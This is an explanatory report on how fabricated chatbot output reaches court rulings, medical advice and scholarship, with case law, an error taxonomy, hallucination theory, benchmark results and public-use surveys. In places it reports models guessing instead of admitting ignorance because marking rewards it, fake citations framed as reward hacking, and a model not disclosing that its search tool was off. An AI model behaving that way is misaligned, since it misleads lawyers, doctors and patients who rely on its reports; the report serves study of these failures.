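# Unverified AI-generated text in medical, legal and academic decisions: harms and safeguards

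## What fabricated AI text is and how it reaches a decision

A chatbot is a program that answers in ordinary language using a large language model, a system trained to continue text. Some of what it writes may be fabrication, which is content the model invents and presents as fact. Most people call this "hallucination". Invented court cases, studies, drug doses and accusations are written as fluently and confidently as the rest of a chatbot's output, and people in medicine, law, scholarship and government sometimes act on them without checking.

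A murder case in Georgia shows how fabricated AI text can reach a decision. Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney, used AI software to draft a brief opposing a new trial for Hannah Payne, who had been sentenced to life in prison plus 13 years. Some of the cases in the brief did not exist, and Leslie had not checked them. She also used AI for a proposed order, which is a ruling that a lawyer drafts for the judge to sign. The trial judge adopted much of it, including its false citations, and denied the new trial in September 2025. The Georgia Supreme Court threw out that order in May 2026. In *Payne v. State*, Justice Land (2026), writing for the court, complained that the filings had sidetracked the justices from deciding Payne's appeal.

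In this case, a model wrote something false, a person passed it on unchecked, someone with authority relied on it, and a third party, Payne, was harmed. Reuters, in *AI errors in murder case lead to discipline for Georgia prosecutor* (2026), quoted her lawyer, who said that the State's misconduct was delaying her chance to have her appeal decided. She may well lose the appeal, but she will have waited longer for the decision.

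Lawyers have been filing invented cases since at least *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. Invented cases end up in the ruling itself less often, but Payne's case is not the only example. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, notes that judges in many state courts commonly rely on lawyers to draft their orders. It describes a Georgia divorce case, *Shahid v. Esaam*, in which a trial court relied on nonexistent case law when it refused to reopen the divorce. Berman (2026), in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, reports another such order in *Henry County Schools v. Grant*, which Georgia's Court of Appeals decided in June 2026. Opposing lawyers do not reliably catch invented citations either. According to the ABA Journal, a Minneapolis court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked the other side's citations, which were fictional. The court added that it "should not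 be left as the last line of defense".

### Five kinds of error

Imagine a doctor asks a chatbot for a one-page note on Somnarel, an invented sleeping pill, for elderly patients. Suppose one relevant study exists, in which Okafor and Lindqvist found that Somnarel led to more falls among nursing-home residents. The note could go wrong in five ways.

| Kind of error | What it is | In the doctor's note |
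|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | A citation to a case, paper or report that does not exist | "Harmon and Díaz, *Somnarel and Hip Fracture*", which nobody wrote |
| Chimeric reference | A fabricated reference assembled from parts of real ones | "Petrov and Lindqvist, *Somnarel and Falls on Hospital Wards*": a real topic and one real author, but no such paper |
| Unsupported citation | A citation to a real source that does not bear out the claim | Okafor and Lindqvist, correctly cited, as proof that Somnarel is safe in nursing homes |
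| False statement without a source | A wrong claim with no citation attached | "The usual dose over age 75 is 20 mg", when it is 5 mg |
| Omission | True statements that leave out something the reader needs in order to decide | An accurate account of how well patients sleep, with no mention of falls |

A wholly invented reference is the easiest of these to catch. It takes only an existence check, which establishes whether the cited source exists and whether the citation describes it correctly. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) gives an example from a paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which cited an article on virtual avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe". Anyone who opens the cited journal volume can see that the article is not there. The checker still has to look at what the search finds. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* recounts that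 when a judge looked for a case called *Taylor v. Hott*, the search led to a real case about commercial arbitration, unrelated to the immigration question at hand.

Chimeric references are harder to detect because some of their details are real. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, examined the bibliographies of 50 survey papers about language models and found one that cited a real 2023 paper, Self-Refine, but invented the list of authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. The reference carried the real paper's identifier, so looking that up, probably the quickest way to check that a reference exists, would have confirmed it. Nine of the 13 fabricated references that İlter found were chimeras, and an automatic comparison of author names flagged only two of the nine.

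Distinguishing a chimera from a faulty citation of a real paper is partly a matter of judgment. İlter counted four references with altered titles or names as errors about real works rather than fabrications. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes a range from accurate references, to misattributed real papers, to invented references built from real components.

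An unsupported citation passes every existence check. Finding one requires a support check, which means reading the source to see whether it supports the claim. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, sorted such errors into nine types. Some are obvious when the claim is compared with the source, such as changing 30% of participants to 50%. Others depend on meaning, such as extending a finding about Twitter to all social media, and the eight language models tested had the most trouble with these. People also find the errors difficult to classify, and two researchers who labelled the same samples agreed substantially but not completely on the type of error. Researchers introduced most of the errors in this collection deliberately, so it doesn't show how often each type occurs in practice.

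Unsupported citations are also much older than chatbots. Liu and colleagues cite a 2015 review of the medical literature, which estimated that about a quarter of citations misreported their source and roughly 12% were seriously wrong. An unsupported citation in AI-assisted work is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot was involved in the error, and it is little help in judging whether chatbots do worse than people.

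Payne's case had both kinds of bad citation, and Leslie confused them even when she rechecked her citations. She listed *Bryant v. State* among the cases that did not support her point, but the justices noted that it appears not to exist. They also found another unsupported citation that she had missed.

A checker has nothing to look up when a false statement cites no source. Someone must first notice that the statement needs checking, then work out which record would show the truth. In New Mexico, the lawyer Stephen Aarons filed a ChatGPT-drafted brief in a criminal appeal that included testimony from witnesses who did not exist and attributed false testimony to real people. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026) draws these details from the court's order. The invented witnesses could be caught only by checking the trial record, not by searching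 case law.

Omission is probably the hardest problem to detect. Every sentence in the note about Somnarel could pass both an existence check and a support check, and the doctor would still not learn about the falls. Only a reader who already knows the subject, or who looks beyond the note's sources, is likely to notice the gap.

### What "unverified" means

Text is unverified when nobody has compared it with an independent source. Even a chatbot's correct answer is unverified until someone checks it.

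The District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024), which adopts the rules of the state's Supreme Court, requires anyone who uses generative AI to prepare written submissions to verify that all citations exist, are accurate and are relevant. They must verify references to the evidence in the same way, a requirement that would have covered the New Mexico witnesses. The author may not do this solely with a generative AI tool. The Supreme Court of New South Wales (2025) inserted the word "solely" as a clarification, so a lawyer may still use such a tool for part of the check.

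Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure does not count as verification, because the answer comes from the model that made the mistake. That answer can still carry some information. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had five small models answer multiple-choice questions and then judge whether their own answers were correct. Phalod measured how often a right answer received more confidence than a wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. On difficult reasoning questions, the best model scored 89%. On questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, the same model scored 67% and another scored 36%, worse than chance. These models are far weaker than the chatbots most people use in 2026, and stronger ones may well judge themselves better. But whatever a model's score, a falsehood it picked up in training is likely to affect its second answer as well as its first.

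A different chatbot is a better check than the one that wrote the text, but it still misses many errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material, each in a new conversation, together caught 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by a different model raised the share to 56.7%. Song could not tell whether the gain came from the second model being different or from its being more capable, and the results may not carry over to checking legal citations. Both reviewers may have missed the remaining errors partly because models share mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same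 wrong answer about 60% of the time.

A chatbot's text is still unverified even if the chatbot searched the web before answering, a technique known as retrieval. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that models invented between 3% and 13% of the web addresses they cited even when they had real search results to work from, so someone still has to open each link.

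### What makes a setting high-stakes

A wrong film recommendation wastes an evening. The same failure rate matters much more when the harm is serious or hard to reverse, when the person affected did not choose the tool, and when the reader assumes that the writer has checked the text. All three conditions applied to Payne. No later ruling can undo the months of delay, she had no say in how the prosecutor drafted a brief, and the judge accepted the draft largely as written.

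The reader's assumption is the least visible of the three conditions and a large part of why errors pass from one reader to the next, though it is usually reasonable. In an April 2026 ruling that AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* discusses, the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that lawyers must verify both the citations and the propositions they submit, whatever tools they use. A judge who trusts a brief is relying on the lawyer to have done this. Scholarship depends on similar trust, and in 2025 NeurIPS accepted at least 53 papers that contained fabricated citations. When readers know that a machine wrote the text, which they often don't, automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even against other evidence) can add to the problem.

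A setting can be high-stakes without meeting every condition. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own chest pain chose to use it and is not a third party, but a wrong answer could still kill them.

### How checks go wrong

A check produces a false positive when it flags a sound item, such as when a citation checker reports a real paper as invented. It produces a false negative when it misses a bad item. These errors usually harm different people. A false positive may put an honest student in front of a disciplinary panel, while a false negative lets an invented study reach a patient's doctor.

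How much to trust a flag also depends on the base rate, the share of examined items that are actually bad. When bad items are rare, even a fairly accurate test can flag more sound items than bad ones, because there are so many more sound items.

İlter's audit that found 13 fabrications was a second attempt. The first, which İlter has withdrawn, flagged 939 citations, or 17% of those examined, as leading nowhere, but none of them turned out to be fabricated. Many of these errors occurred because the software that read the papers' PDF files ran identifiers together with the text that followed, which made real references look invented. The first audit also missed every fabrication in the four papers that contained them. It read no citations from three of those papers and missed all four fabrications in the other. The corrected base rate was 13 in 9,012. İlter reached the new verdicts with an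 AI assistant's help, and no second person checked them, so the exact count could change slightly, but the rate is very unlikely to approach 17%.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

In laboratory tests, researchers put set questions to a model and mark the answers to measure how often it fabricates under those conditions. To learn whether people would believe the fabrications, researchers need user trials, which compare how people decide with and without a chatbot.

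A medical case report on one well-documented patient is enough to show that a particular harm can happen and how. Even a large number of reports can't show how often it happens, because nobody counts the people who asked an AI the same question and came to no harm. Court records describe in unusual detail who wrote what, who failed to check it and what the court did about it, but they are also incomplete because they cover only the fabrications that somebody noticed.

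Audits of published papers come closest to measuring how common fabricated references are in the literature they sample, but they rarely establish where a reference came from. İlter points out that an author working from memory, or a faulty reference manager, could produce some of the same errors as a chatbot. An audit that checks only whether sources exist also misses real sources that don't support the claims they are cited for. Disciplinary disputes, such as those over students accused of using AI, can show what an institution accepted as proof and whether the accused had a fair chance to answer it, but they often cannot settle who wrote the text.

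## Why chatbots fabricate, and how often they do so in tests

Developers first train the model behind a chatbot on an enormous body of text (pretraining), then adjust how it responds to people (post-training). In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining makes some false statements almost unavoidable, and that post-training then rewards the model for guessing instead of answering "I don't know". Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

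### Why models get rare facts wrong

During pretraining, a model learns to produce text that resembles what it has read. It learns spelling and grammar easily because they follow patterns that recur in millions of documents. No such pattern helps it predict a stranger's birthday, so unless it has read the date somewhere, any day of the year is as plausible as any other. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

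Their proof compares writing a true statement with an easier task, recognising one. Imagine a pile of statements about birthdays, half of them true and half of them random falsehoods. Anyone can use a language model to sort the pile, by accepting a statement whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's error rate when it writes is tied to its error rate when it sorts:

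writing errors ≥ 2 × sorting errors − (acceptable answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

A birthday has 364 wrong dates and two acceptable answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle fraction is only about half a percent. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their real share of the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by scaling those probabilities up or down. Because both terms are small, the sorting errors matter most. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones sorts them at chance and gets 50% wrong. Doubling that gives 100%, so nearly every birthday it writes will be wrong.

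How many facts are this hard depends on how often they appear in the training text. The proof uses Alan Turing's idea that the facts seen only once can be used to estimate how much remains unseen. If 200 of 1,000 mentions of birthdays concern people who come up only once, the chance that the next mention will concern somebody new is about 20%. Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full formula subtracts 2/364, δ, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples, the first and last terms are each about half a percentage point, so the minimum is about 19%, less δ.

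Chatbots probably get citations wrong for the same reason they get birthdays wrong, which is that some details appear too rarely in the training text to be learned reliably. The name, court, year and page number of a landmark case appear together in thousands of documents, while those of an obscure ruling may appear together only once. A model learns the format of a citation from all of these documents, so it can write a correctly formatted citation to the obscure ruling even though it has seen very little text containing the details.

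*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that fits this explanation. The researchers asked models short questions about obscure but real things, such as paintings in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations, and about paintings and papers that the researchers had invented. The models fabricated answers more often about the real items than about the invented ones, for which they were more likely to say they didn't know. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item appears in the training text just enough to prompt a guess. If so, a test that asks only about things that don't exist may make a model look safer than it is.

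The theory's minimum error rate applies to pretrained models, so it doesn't show that every chatbot must fabricate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could avoid all such errors by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and saying "I don't know" to everything else.

The proof also assumes that the training text contains no mistakes. Real training text contains many, and models repeat some of them. An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, doesn't count these repeated mistakes as hallucinations. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, a "fact" in that framework is any statement that the source documents could contain, whether or not it is true. If someone had posted a forged study of Somnarel, the invented sleeping pill in the earlier example, a model that repeated its findings would be stating a fact in this sense, even though the doctor would be just as badly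 misled.

### Why guessing pays

Developers can use post-training to teach a model to admit ignorance, and to some extent they do. But they also compare models on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. On a question where a model has a 30% chance of being right, it would average 0.3 points by guessing and zero by answering "I don't know". Guessing never lowers its score, however unsure it is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit.

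A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If *p* is the chance of being right and a wrong answer costs *k* points, a guess is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*k* on average. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and setting the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). Guessing then beats abstaining only when *p* is greater than *t*. (They print the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

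| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (threshold 50%) | Penalty 3 (threshold 75%) | Penalty 9 (threshold 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Each figure is the average score from guessing, and abstaining always scores zero. A model tuned to do well in the "no penalty" column should always answer. The last column is closer to the situation of a lawyer looking for precedents, since one invented case can do more harm than several good ones can offset.

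This trade-off persists in recent models. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. It would have scored higher than Mythos 5 on a benchmark that counted only right answers.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) proposes a similar incentive to fabricate references. Post-training often rewards answers that evaluators prefer, and many evaluators don't look up references because it takes time. To them, a fabricated reference seems to support a claim as well as a real one.

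The explanation based on marking is less secure than the one based on rare facts. Kalai and colleagues prove by simple arithmetic that right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing, but they don't show how much of the fabrication in real chatbots comes from it. They reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, in which the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. This suggests that something in post-training made the model overconfident, but the benchmarks may not have been the cause.

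### Scholarship

*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models, nearly all released in 2025, for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 areas of computer science. Software then searched bibliographic databases and the web for every title. Of the 331,809 references it could read, half were invalid, meaning it found no closely matching title. The share of invalid references ranged from 14% for DeepSeek's model to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan.

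Xu and colleagues checked 400 of the invalid references by hand and agreed with the software on 392. But the software compared only titles, so it accepted references with real titles and false authors. The prompt raised fabrication rates by requiring a fixed number of references. If it required ten and a model could produce only six real ones, the model had to invent four or return fewer than requested. The researchers call their results a controlled baseline rather than an estimate of what happens when people write papers.

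References with recent dates were more likely to be invalid, with 28% of those dated 2000 invalid compared with 99% of those dated 2025. This roughly fits the theory of rare facts, since newer papers have had less time to collect mentions. Another, simpler reason is that the models' training text ended before or during 2025, so it could have included few papers from that year, if any.

Newer models still often fabricate references when they answer from memory. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* tested models without web search and found fabrication rates from 10.2% to 98.4% of responses. Across the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses were fabricated and only 31.8% were correct in every detail. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, partly because it declined to answer about half the time, which only one other model ever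 did. Roughly a fifth of the references it did give were fabricated.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* collects results from 2023 for models answering from memory: GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Those tests used different questions from the ones behind the figures above, so the comparison doesn't show that models have got worse since GPT-4. But it does show that we shouldn't assume the problem disappeared with newer models, at least when search is off.

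Search helps, though how much depends on the test. Xu and colleagues found no consistent benefit, but they turned search on together with step-by-step reasoning and reached every model through an intermediary service, so it is hard to tell how much useful searching the models did. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, used the search tools built by the models' developers. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and lead authors of 931 real papers and asked for the full references. About 84% of the individual details were right, but only 51% of the references were right in every detail.

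Some of these errors were as small as a wrong page number. In others, the model had substituted a different paper, so the authors, title and journal were all wrong. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones, even though the models could look up both. When a separate program fetched the official record of each paper and the model corrected its reference against that record, the share of references with no errors rose to 78%.

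Models fabricate least when they can choose from a list of sources. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), researchers gave models real bibliographic records to cite from. The share of citations that matched none of these records averaged 1.2% or less for every model.

### Law

Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested commercial legal research tools that search a case-law database before they answer. The tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. These figures include answers that misstated the law or cited a real case that did not support them, though people sometimes quote them as a rate of invented cases.

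Newer results on invented authorities are far better. *NitiBench+* (2026) asked 33 models questions about Thai statutes and checked whether each section they cited existed. Without a search tool, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2% of the sections they cited. With one, all 13 proprietary models invented few or none. Some small open models still invented around a fifth of their citations with the tool available, because they rarely or never used it. Someone therefore has to make sure that a model given a search tool uses it.

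Statutes are a favourable case because a country has a limited number of them, their sections are numbered, and other documents constantly quote the important ones. Court decisions are far more numerous, and many are rarely mentioned, so the rate for invented cases could be much higher than 0.2%. In this test, *NitiBench+* also checked only whether the cited statutes exist, so the 0.2% leaves out citations of real statutes that don't support the claim.

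Fan and colleagues made a support check as well, across law, medical guidelines and academic research. They took many of their legal questions from Magesh and colleagues. A second model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, and the chatbot had to cite a source for every factual claim. A third model then opened the cited sources, including PDFs, and marked a claim as a hallucination if the reference was wrong or the source did not bear out what the chatbot had written. These are the percentages of claims that failed for two leading models of late 2025:

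| Model | Legal questions | Research questions | Medical guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 |

On the legal questions, search helped one model moderately and the other not at all. Where search helped, it mostly removed bad references. On the research questions, the share of claims with a bad reference fell from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 39% to 7% for Opus 4.5. But even with search, 52% of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims and 30% of Opus 4.5's went beyond what their sources supported. Checking that a reference exists would therefore miss most of the remaining errors. These errors occurred partly because the models often found a paper but couldn't open the PDF.

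The marking was imperfect. On about 120 claims that two people also marked, the judging model's marks matched theirs 97% of the time on whether the reference was right and 88% of the time on whether its content supported the claim. The true rates could easily be several points higher or lower, but even with an error of that size, the 30% rate would not be small.

Fan and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions for *HalluHard*, on which GPT-5 without search had an average hallucination rate of 72%. They note that OpenAI's GPT-5 models had rates of around 1% on LongFact, an older test about well-documented topics, even without search. The two tests mark answers differently, but much of the gap probably comes from how well known the subjects are. A chatbot's hallucination rate therefore means little without a description of the questions.

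### Medicine

*HalluHard* counts a medical claim as failed if the cited source doesn't support it, even when the claim is correct, so its high failure rates are not rates of bad medical advice. For example, a claim fails if a chatbot gives the correct dose of a drug but cites a guideline that doesn't mention the dose. The results do show that a doctor could not rely on the citations to confirm the advice.

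Other medical tests judge the advice itself. HealthBench Professional grades answers on clinicians' tasks against a rubric. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 after an adjustment for length, up from 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike a citation check, a rubric can deduct points for omissions. But the overall score doesn't separate omissions from fabrications, so a model could lose the same number of points for leaving out a real side effect as for inventing one.

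Medical conversations also go wrong when the person asking supplies something false, such as a misremembered diagnosis or an article that doesn't exist. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) tested part of this problem in medicine and other fields. Researchers gave seven models true and false claims, each with a real citation, a fabricated one or none. On average across all the claims, adding either kind of citation made the models hallucinate more often. Every model hallucinated most often when a true claim had a fabricated citation.

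Real citations attached to true claims also raised hallucination in six of the seven models, by between 2.8 and 15.6 percentage points. In some conditions, fabricated citations reduced hallucination in three models, perhaps because they prompted closer scrutiny of the claim. On balance, though, the results suggest that someone who pastes in a report containing an invented study and asks a chatbot to build on it may well get more fabrications back.

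### The latest models

The most recent comparison is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which tests factual recall in fields that include law and health. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, with 79% of questions right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it got about 12% of the questions wrong. On the other 9%, it declined to answer or was only partly right.

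Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did *not* get right, so it measures how often a model without the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining. For Fable 5.2, the rate is 12 out of 21, or about 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, at 4%, so it answered at most 4% of all the questions wrongly. Outside Google's models, the lowest rate was 8%, for a very small model called LFM3-1.7B. It probably declined most questions, which makes it safe but not very useful.

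Models have improved quickly on this measure. In April 2026, the lowest hallucination rate on the list was 17% and the best accuracy was 57%. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the two lists are not directly comparable, but removing them should have made the newer results look worse.

Errors in ordinary use are harder to measure. In 2025 OpenAI examined real ChatGPT conversations with web search available. For GPT-4o, 12.9% of claims were incorrect and 20.6% of responses contained at least one major error. For GPT-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. People ask ChatGPT about recipes and travel as well as law and medicine, so these rates do not measure how often it makes errors in legal briefs.

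OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had complained of such errors. It warns that these conversations are unusually error-prone and that the rates do not describe normal use. In another test, OpenAI gave each model a task that normally needs a web search and disabled the search tool. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose this ten times as often as Astra. The improvement is worthwhile because a user who thinks a chatbot has searched may trust its answer more.

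Some older figures are therefore out of date. The range of 17% to 33% is no longer a good estimate of how often a leading model with search invents legal authorities, and the 14% to 95% in *GHOSTCITE* does not describe the best models of late 2026. Two findings have held up better. Models released in 2026 still fabricated many biomedical references when they couldn't search, and models with search still made many claims that their real sources did not support. The evidence for the second finding is from late 2025, and today's models may well do better.

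### How small rates add up

Even a low rate can be a problem in a long document. If each citation has a probability *p* of being fabricated, then a document with *n* citations has no fabrications with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a model fabricates 1% of its citations, which is close to the worst rate in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, a brief with 30 citations has a 26% chance of containing at least one fabrication. The chance is about 6% at a rate of 0.2%, which the best models achieved on Thai statutes, and 79% at a rate of 5%. To bring the chance below 1%, a model would have to fabricate no more than about one citation in 3,000.

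The formula assumes that the citations are independent, so that one fabrication makes another neither more nor less likely, which is almost certainly false. Some topics are much harder than others. In *GHOSTCITE*, 2.6% of the DeepSeek model's citations were invalid in computer vision, compared with 52.5% in a miscellaneous category. Errors also repeat within a conversation. In *HalluHard*, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a chatbot's first answer reappeared later, apparently because the model drew on its own earlier mistakes.

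When fabrications cluster, fewer documents are affected, but the affected documents contain more of them. If 1,000 briefs have 30 citations each and 1% of the citations are fabricated, there are 300 fabrications. If these are independent, about 260 briefs will contain at least one. If each affected brief contains six, only 50 briefs will be affected. In İlter's audit of 50 survey papers, all 13 fabricated references were in four papers, whereas random spread would have put them in about 11.

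The 26% figure is therefore probably too high for a typical brief and too low for one on an obscure point of law, where a lawyer may be most tempted to ask a chatbot for help. Because fabricated citations cluster, finding one makes others in the same document more likely, so it makes sense to check every other citation.

These rates don't measure how much harm the fabrications would cause. Laboratory tests count an article by "John Smith and Jane Doe" and a false citation with a real title and a working identifier as equal errors, although a reader is much more likely to believe the second. The tests also end once the chatbot has answered, so they don't measure whether anyone would believe the answer, check it or act on it.

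## What happens when members of the public rely on a chatbot

About a third of American adults now ask chatbots about their health. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, put the share at 32%, and Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* put it at 34% a few months later. Raynes and Maese, in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, report 25% from an earlier Gallup survey. Fewer people seem to use chatbots for legal problems. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* describes a UK survey in which 16% of people with a recent dispute had consulted a chatbot about it. Which?, a British consumer group, asked how often people use AI instead of a professional in *Consumer use and attitudes towards AI search tools*.

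| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KFF | 1,343 US adults, February–March 2026 | Sought health information or advice from AI in the past year | 32% |
| Pew Research Center | 3,488 US adults, June 2026 | Ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |
| Raynes and Maese | Over 5,500 US adults, October–December 2025 | Have used AI for health information or advice | 25% |
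| JUSTICE | 1,428 people in the UK with a legal dispute in the past two years, December 2025–January 2026 | Used a chatbot for "help, information, or advice" about it | 16% |
| Which? | 2,092 UK adults who search with AI, September 2025 | Often or always use it as a substitute for a professional | 19% (health), 13% (legal) |

Some people act on the answers. Among Americans who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days, 14% told Gallup that its advice had led them to skip a visit to a doctor or other provider. Some of those visits were probably unnecessary, but a survey can't show how many. In KFF's poll, 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider.

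People with legal problems rarely rely on a chatbot alone. Only 6% of the chatbot users in JUSTICE's survey did so. Chatbot users drew on an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. One of them asked a chatbot to put an email from their own lawyer into "normal person language". But chatbot users were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (34%, compared with 45% of everyone else), and JUSTICE has not yet studied whether they act on what chatbots tell them.

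There is less evidence on whether people check what chatbots tell them. In a Which? survey, 23% of people who search with AI said they often or always compare one AI tool's results with another's, which is a weak check because models make some of the same mistakes. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed an international online sample in May 2024. Of the 63 people who had used chatbots for health information, 12 said they had cross-checked it and 30 said they had followed the advice. That sample is small, and the survey is old. In a May poll of 2,480 US adults, KFF (2026) found that 69% of those who use AI for health at least monthly were confident that they could tell true information from false.

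Even these modest rates may overstate how often people check. Most people know they should check, so some may say they did when they didn't, and they may remember the times they checked better than the times they didn't. "Cross-checking" could also mean glancing at a search page, where the first item is often another AI-written summary. Some of the doctor's visits that people reported to KFF were probably already planned, since over half of Gallup's recent users said they had used AI to do research before seeing a doctor.

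### A trial with 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, reports a trial that recorded people's decisions instead of asking about their habits. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults and asked them to imagine having the symptoms described in a written scenario. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a very severe headache at the cinema.

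Three doctors wrote ten such scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web) or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in this last group, the control group, used a search engine or went to a trusted website, most often the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups supplied 600 answers.

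The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, with no person involved.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
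| Participant chose the best course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that the control group succeeded at most about 48% of the time. The control group and the chatbot users did about equally well at choosing a course of action. Overall, 43% of answers were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

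Choosing the right course of action probably matters more for a patient's safety than naming the condition. On that measure, people who used the chatbots did about as well as people who used a search engine and the NHS website. People without a good public website might have gained more from a chatbot.

The 94.9% average for the models alone may also overstate their accuracy. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so a longer answer was more likely to include a match. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Still, the number of conditions named is unlikely to explain a gap of 60 percentage points.

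Participants didn't seem to notice that the chatbots had failed to help. Those who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends or family for medical purposes.

### Where the right answers went

About a third of the right answers were lost before the model gave its advice, and roughly half of the rest afterwards. To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario.

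In 16 of the 30 conversations, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and in nine of those the participant never added any more symptoms. One person with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about the pain but left out where it was, how bad it was and how often it came. The scenario included all of these details, but the participant may not have known that they mattered. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which left the model little room to suggest anything else.

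When a model named a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

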